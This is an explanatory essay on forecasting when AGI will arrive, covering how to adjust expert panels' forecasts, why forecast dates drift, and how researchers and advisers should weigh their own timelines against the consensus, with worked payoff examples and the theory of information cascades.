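A researcher who adjusts a panel's AGI timeline for its past errors should use the typical error over all of the panel's resolved forecasts, not only the ones that made headlines. Adjusting by the most embarrassing error gives absurd results. In 2024, researchers surveyed by ESPAI put a solution to a problem like the Millennium ones about 30 years away, and it came in under two. That forecast was too long by a factor of 15, or 28 years. Dividing a 24-year AGI forecast by 15 puts AGI less than two years away, and subtracting 28 years puts it four years in the past.

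The panel may also have already corrected for its past errors, as superforecasters seem to have done since 2022. If so, adjusting its new forecasts for those errors would count them twice. Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and public opinion have often been too early. LEAP's experts were forecasting an affordable commercial product that most of the panel would recognize as AGI, so their error on it may be smaller than their errors on test scores, or in the opposite direction.

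### Forecasts that drift

If an expert panel's forecast dates keep moving in one direction, the next move is partly predictable, and a researcher who can predict it should adjust their own forecast now. A probability should already reflect what its holder expects to learn. For example, a researcher who gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance but is sure that next year's news will raise it to 40% already has good reason to believe 40%.

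FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* states the rule as "Good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update." This is slightly too strong. Rational forecasters can think a rise is more likely than a fall, as long as the average change they expect is zero. For example, the researcher at 30% could consistently expect a 75% chance of rising to 35% and a 25% chance of falling to 15%, because the average of those outcomes, weighted by probability, is still 30%.

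The rule applies to probabilities, not median dates. If someone thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, their median date is always about 13.5 years away, so every year without AGI pushes it back by a year. They can expect this and still be consistent, because the delays balance the chance that AGI arrives soon. A median that keeps moving later is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, while one that moves earlier as the years pass means the news has been surprising.

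The AI Futures Project's record shows both kinds of movement. The April 2026 dates are approximate:

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo's median date for AGI | Lifland's |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

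Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's AI timeline got shorter five times in a row. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16. This suggests Lifland was reacting too little to each piece of news, as many people were. Lifland noted making the first change after badly underestimating AI's scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks.

But the drift then reversed. FutureSearch charted the dates of fifteen forecasters and groups and found that during 2025, only Todd moved his date earlier. Many of the others, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the Metaculus community, moved theirs later. Then everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Someone who noticed the drift toward later dates in January 2026 and added another year in anticipation would have moved the wrong way.

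In the April reversal, Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5, because the time horizons of new models had kept growing quickly. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon needed for a fully automated coder from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At a four-month doubling time, lowering that requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. The lower requirement rests on a personal impression, whereas the doubling time comes from published measurements that a skeptic could check.

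Forecasters can also mistake a shift in revenue share toward a faster-growing company for an acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an 8-fold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth rate increases.

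### The case for longer timelines

Not all of the best-known skeptics of short timelines forecast later dates than the consensus. Erdil's forecast of 2040, for example, is earlier than LEAP's. Tamay Besiroglu, who has collaborated with Erdil, moved to a later date between 2023 and 2025, while most of the forecasters in FutureSearch's chart moved to earlier ones.

People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research but deny that everything else will follow quickly. According to Tadepalli, they expect progress to depend on things AI researchers can't produce themselves, such as data from other fields. METR studied only AI research, so its report contains no evidence on this point. Someone who already expected automated AI research by 2028 but AGI only in 2045 has little reason to change the AGI date.

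Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which many people, including him, had thought was out of the race. Its Gemini 4 models have caught up on public benchmarks, although its own data on automated research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. He argues that DeepMind should have fallen further behind if AI's help with research were already decisive, but acknowledges that its internal models may still be weaker.

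#### Benchmarks and work

Naam (2026) compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with new data from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does inside those companies. Extending METR's trend gives the best AI on September 1 a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times Naam's central figure for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes). When Naam compares the same models, the gap shrinks to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

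How much later AGI should come depends on whether real work is only behind or is also improving more slowly. Take Kokotajlo's requirement of a one-year horizon for a fully automated coder, about 2,000 working hours:

| Starting time horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if it doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.7 hours (benchmark trend) | 6.2 | 2.1 years | 6.2 years |
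| 12 minutes (OpenAI's own work) | 13.3 | 4.4 years | 13.3 years |

At the faster growth rate, a 133-fold gap delays the date by little more than two years, so the case for a long delay depends on growth being slower. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend, but that is only four months of data. Critics have told Naam that some of the recorded tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. If Kokotajlo set the one-year requirement high because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, it may also be too strict for measurements on real work.

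#### Slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for gradual change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies are slow to reorganize their work around new technology.

Anthropic published a chart showing AI taking over more of its research tasks, and some people took it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Narayanan replied that handing tasks to AI is several steps away from faster progress, and further still from an explosion. He notes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster. He expects the same in other jobs, with people doing the work between tasks because nobody can specify that work well enough to hand it over.

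The arithmetic supports Narayanan if the work left to people is large. When AI does 90% of a job instantly and a person still has to do the other 10%, the job goes at most ten times as fast. If the person has to do half, it goes at most twice as fast. Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which is possible only if the work they still do themselves takes less than about 8% of the time the whole job used to take. Either their jobs contain very little of the work Narayanan describes, or they are overestimating the speed-up.

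His argument is mostly about how fast the economy changes. A researcher can accept it without changing their date for AGI, because LEAP's definition of AGI doesn't require employers to have adopted it. Slow adoption would delay the tax revenue, layoffs and growth that people expect from AGI more than it would delay AGI itself.

Narayanan's view can also be tested fairly soon. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and has plausibly automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. Narayanan predicts that nothing sudden will happen as the automated share approaches 100%. If it gets there and the pace of progress barely changes, people with short timelines should make them much longer. If progress speeds up sharply instead, the strongest evidence for human bottlenecks will be gone.

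### Reasons that don't justify leaving the consensus

Some people move to short timelines after learning that AI could improve itself, each generation building the next one faster. The argument may be new to them, but the mathematician I. J. Good published it in 1965. Erdil knows it thoroughly and still thinks such a feedback loop is unlikely within three years. Similarly, someone may have just realized that companies adopt technology slowly, but the economists on the LEAP panel have known this for their whole careers. METR's measurement, by contrast, was new in November.

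Agreement among colleagues is a weak reason too. Lifland's forecast moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, partly, Lifland thinks, because of spending a lot of time with people who had shorter timelines. In 2021, when the forecast was 2060, Lifland had discounted short timelines on the theory that people drawn to AI safety are biased toward them. Colleagues' influence and suspicion of their views can bias a forecast in opposite directions, and neither is a substitute for evidence about AI.

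The AI Futures Project gives some weight to AI company researchers who keep predicting that AI will soon automate their work. It reasons that if none of them expected this by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some of them expecting it must count slightly in its favor. But it can't count for much. If there were a 90% chance that some researchers would predict automation by 2029 even if it weren't going to happen, their prediction would multiply the odds by at most about 1.1.

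Of the reasons to depart from the consensus timeline, having been right once is the easiest to overrate. The accuracy of *AI 2027* depends on what one measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and they raised this to about 75% in July. In November they estimated that AI's own contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. If AGI arrives in 2027, many people will remember that Kokotajlo named that year in 2022. But by January 2026 Kokotajlo had moved the forecast to the end of 2030, and a fair score would have to include the later forecast too.

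## Should researchers act on their own forecast or on the consensus?

The best action depends on how likely AGI is to come early or late and on how much each kind of work would achieve in either case, so it isn't always the one that suits the most likely forecast.

Suppose a safety researcher can choose between two projects. The short project is worth 10 if AGI comes soon and 2 if it doesn't. The long project takes a decade and is worth 4 if AGI comes soon and 8 if it doesn't. If p is the chance that AGI comes soon, the short project is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) on average and the long one is worth 4p + 8(1 − p), so the short project is better only when p is above 50%.

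If the long project's area is so crowded that one more person there achieves half as much, the threshold drops to 20%. A researcher who gives early AGI a 40% chance thinks late AGI is more likely, but should still choose the short project, which is worth 5.2 on average, compared with 3.2 for the long one.

| Crowded area | Short project (soon / not soon) | Long project (soon / not soon) | Short project is better if the chance of "soon" is above |
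|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 / 2 | 4 / 8 | 50% |
| Long | 10 / 2 | 2 / 4 | 20% |
| Short | 5 / 1 | 4 / 8 | 87.5% |

Choosing between one's own forecast and the consensus matters only if the probability at which a researcher should switch projects lies between them. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of early AGI at 70%, a panel puts it at 30%, and the choice is between a project suited to short timelines and one suited to long timelines. If neither area is crowded, the two forecasts favor different projects. If one area is crowded, both forecasts favor the project in the other. Finding out who else is working on a problem can therefore be more useful than arguing about dates.

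When the threshold does lie between the two numbers, the researcher should normally act on their all-things-considered forecast.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of credible dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. Well-informed people from different fields still disagree, so anyone who settles on a narrow range must think that few of the others understand the question better. Many of these well-informed people also have wide ranges.

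Ord uses Kokotajlo's forecast as an example. At the time, Kokotajlo's median year for AI that matches top human experts was 2030. He gave a 28% chance that it would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. Someone who prepared only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

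Ord's own 80% range for "transformative AI" is even wider, from three to a hundred years away, with a median of 2038. He defines the term as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress.

Ord applies this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He used to think there wasn't time for another one. But he gives transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have and is still better than any quicker project worth less than that. He adds that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which favors quick projects and sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

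A field should therefore prepare for both early and late AI. Ord thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for early arrival. People already working on AI safety may instead neglect projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field or rising through a government department. Long-range plans also need to depend less on today's conditions, because the leading companies and political climate may be different by 2035.

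### Do short timelines deserve extra weight?

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Broad Timelines* agreed with many of Ord's points but argued that most people should still focus on short timelines. Trevor Levin, in the newsletter Multiplier, credits Ryan Greenblatt with two reasons for that focus. If AI arrives late, many more people will have worked on its risks by then, so one person's contribution matters less. If it arrives soon, researchers already know roughly which companies, techniques and political leaders will matter, so they can aim their work better.

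Levin considers someone who could start a policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree. The degree would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If they plan around a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, the options are equal, because they would get seven years of work without the degree or five years at 1.4 times the effect with it.

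Levin then uses Greenblatt's rough estimate of when the most important decisions about AI will be made, and gives extra weight to the periods in which one person has more influence:

| Period | Share of important decisions | Weight for influence | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

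Both options are equally good after 2036, so only the first three rows matter. Without the weights, the degree scores 63 (1.4 × 45) and starting work immediately scores 60 (15 + 45). With them, starting immediately scores 87 and the degree scores 60. Levin says the weights could be totally wrong, since they come from answers to a slightly different survey question. But starting immediately scores higher whenever work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years, so the conclusion holds even if the true weight is far below 3.

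The 44% is a guide to where effort counts, not an estimate of the chance that AI will transform the world before 2029.

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), raise a different consideration. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one. They each estimated how good a future without a takeover would be, on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on when AI fully automates AI research:

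| Full automation of AI research by | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill rate AI arriving in 2027 lower than in 2035, mainly because a sudden arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They rate 2045 lower than 2035 mainly because authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence by then. On these numbers, work aimed at 2027 has to reduce the risk of takeover by 29% more (Taylor) or 54% more (MacAskill) than work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable. Forethought suggests that experienced people who can start safety work now may well meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because spending large sums well takes years. The estimates are very rough. Taylor and MacAskill differ almost fivefold on the value for 2027, and they say their ranking could have been different on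 another day.

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, weighs similar arguments and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's forecast instead of the median. He points out that switching from short-timeline to long-timeline plans is easier than switching the other way. Someone who fully accepts the LEAP panel's answers could therefore reasonably plan for AGI in about 2045, the 30th percentile, even though their median is about 2057. Delaney also thinks people with identical forecasts should specialize differently, with employees of AI companies focusing on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones.

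Giving extra weight to short timelines can also justify harmful work. One LessWrong reader objected that AI companies use the same reasoning when they say AI is coming soon, so they should build it first and make it safe. Another replied that the companies would race whether or not they had a good argument. Either way, a project that speeds up AI could do damage if the forecast is wrong, unlike the projects in the first example, and the researcher has to subtract that damage from the project's value.

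### Why a field should not bet on one date

Each extra person in an area usually adds less than the one before, so a field should spread its effort even if all its researchers have the same forecast. Suppose 100 researchers all give early AGI a 60% chance, and four times as many people in an area achieve only twice as much. With the payoffs from the first example, and before either area is crowded, one person's work is worth 6.8 on average on the short project and 5.6 on the long one. If all 100 choose the short project, their work is worth 68 in total. If 60 choose the short project and 40 choose the long one, the total is about 88.

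*Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor* summarizes a related argument by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. If the evidence slightly favors theory A over theory B, it is rational for each scientist to believe A and work on it. But if they all do, nobody finds out whether B was right, which can reduce the community's chance of finding the truth.

A researcher who accepts the consensus can still work on a minority view because few others are studying it, without believing that the minority is right. But spending years on an idea you think is probably wrong is hard, and someone who believes in it will probably pursue it better. A field therefore benefits if some of its members work from their independent impressions, as long as their mistakes waste mostly their own time.

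*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009) uses a computer model to show that avoiding approaches others have taken can help a field. Simulated scientists who favored what others had already discovered did worse than those who worked independently, while "mavericks" who avoided others' approaches did far better than both. In mixed groups, the mavericks also made the followers more productive. The model can't show how many mavericks AI safety needs.

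### Information cascades

People who copy one another can stop new evidence from reaching the group. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) introduced the original model of this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. People decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private clue, which is right with probability p, and sees earlier people's choices but not their clues.

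*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review, explains the model with three people. Ann goes first and follows her clue. Bob can work out Ann's clue from her choice. If his clue agrees with hers, he makes the same choice, and if it doesn't, the two clues cancel out and he flips a coin. Suppose Ann and Bob both adopt. Carol knows that Ann's clue was good and that Bob's probably was too, so she should adopt even if her own clue is bad. The next person learns nothing from Carol's choice, because she would have adopted whatever her clue was. That person and everyone after them are therefore in Carol's position and should also adopt whatever their own clues are, which is called an information cascade.

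Suppose each clue is right 75% of the time. After two people, there is a 65.6% chance that a cascade has started on the right answer and a 15.6% chance that one has started on the wrong answer. Otherwise the two choices cancel out and the process starts again. The chance of ending up in the right cascade is therefore 65.6/(65.6 + 15.6), or 81%. The general formula is:

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

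A thousand people could be almost certain of the answer if they pooled their clues, but this crowd does only slightly better than one person acting alone, who is right 75% of the time.

Public evidence makes people more likely to end up in the right cascade. In the 1992 model, the chance rises from 81% to 86% if an average of one clue becomes public for every 1,000 people, and to 98% with ten. A cascade rests on the evidence of only one or two people, so a single public clue can break it even after thousands have joined. A researcher with unusual evidence about AI therefore helps others more by publishing that evidence than by publishing only a forecast date.

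A crowd's judgment can get worse when a slightly better-informed person goes first. Suppose Ann goes first, and everyone knows that her clue is a little more reliable than theirs. Bob should then copy her whatever his own clue is, and so should everyone after him, so the crowd relies on one clue instead of at least two. The Talmud describes a court that avoided this problem by having its junior judges vote first, and US Navy courts use a similar order. For the same reason, a survey of AI timelines should collect people's answers before showing them a famous forecaster's.

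Information cascades depend on people having only a few options. If people can choose any point on a scale, even weak private evidence usually moves their answers a little, and later people can learn from the change. This is a good reason to share probabilities instead of labels like "short timelines". Forecasters who defer heavily can still slow the crowd's learning, as the simulations of people guessing a cow's weight showed.

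In laboratory experiments, people copy others less than they should. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments and found that the average player went against their own clue only when the odds that it was wrong were higher than 2 to 1, although anything above 1 to 1 would have justified doing so. This reluctance costs players money but gives later players more information. AI forecasting may be worse off than these experiments, because every player had a clue, while many people who give a date for AGI have no evidence of their own.

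### How to report a forecast that differs from the consensus

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) suspects that people treat one another's timelines as independent when most of what they know comes from the same ten or so people. He suggests that people without their own view say whom they are deferring to and how, and that anyone who asks for a date also ask where it came from. A commenter added that people may think they are judging a technical argument when they are trusting the person who made it, and that they may never hear the counterarguments.

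A researcher who disagrees with the LEAP panel might write something like this:

Based on my own reading of the evidence, I think there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2039, using LEAP's definition. The panel's answers imply about 20%. Taking that into account, I would plan on 30%. I am above the panel mainly because METR has since found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. I think there is a 25% chance that METR will find the same at another company by the end of 2027. I will move to 45% if it does and to 25% if it doesn't.

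This report gives two forecasts because they have different uses. The 50% forecast is the independent impression that Lewis wants people to publish so that others can combine it with their own. The 30% forecast is for making decisions, and also reflects how much the researcher trusts the panel.

The definition keeps the researcher and the reader from arguing about different events. Readers can use the reason to check whether they have already counted the same evidence, and the test to see later whether the researcher changed their mind as promised. The test's numbers are consistent, because 25% of 45 plus 75% of 25 is 30.

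A single date would leave out most of a forecaster's uncertainty. Ord points out that a policymaker who hears "four years" will take it to mean three to five, when the forecaster may think there is a 10% chance of one year and a 10% chance of more than 25.

### The costs of being wrong and of staying silent

In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), safety researchers discussing their field's mistakes named both "pushing weird or extreme views" and "not enough independent thought". A researcher with an unusual forecast risks the first mistake by publishing it and the second by keeping quiet.

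Ord worries that if people name a year and it passes without incident, the public will write them off. He expects this to happen to some extent in 2027, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction when it was meant as an illustrative scenario. That would be a bad time for safety researchers to lose credibility, because if AGI arrives late, people will still need to listen to them in the years before it.

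Staying silent can do more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a warning would lead to precautions worth 100 if AGI comes soon, and would lose the field influence worth 20 if it doesn't. The warning is worth giving if the chance of AGI coming soon is above about 17% (20/120). If the researcher gives a probability and the audience understands it, the loss when AGI doesn't come soon might be only 5, and the threshold falls to about 5% (5/105). Clear reporting therefore makes it worthwhile to warn about less likely events.

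Audiences won't always remember the probability a researcher attached to a forecast. Researchers who also publish short-range forecasts protect their credibility, because people can then judge them on many questions instead of one.

### Choosing research and advising governments

A researcher who chooses the wrong project mostly wastes their own time, and colleagues who chose differently can make up for some of the loss. But a government usually makes one policy for everyone, and its mistakes harm people who never agreed to the risk. The benefit of having some people act on unusual views is therefore a good reason to choose an unusual research project, but a poor reason to recommend an unusual policy.

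An adviser should start with the range of expert forecasts and then give their own, with the reasons for any difference. Ord warns of two mistakes officials make when experts disagree. One is to believe whichever credible date they like best, which he compares to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the volcano beside the town will erupt next year. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to go away, which probably won't happen until it is too late to do much.

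The LEAP panel gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Many precautions are cheap enough to be justified at that probability, so an official doesn't have to decide whether the panel or an adviser who forecasts 30% is right. But if a more expensive policy is worth adopting only above 25%, the adviser's forecast supports it and the panel's doesn't. The adviser can still recommend the policy, but should tell the official that the recommendation depends on the adviser being right and most of the panel being wrong.
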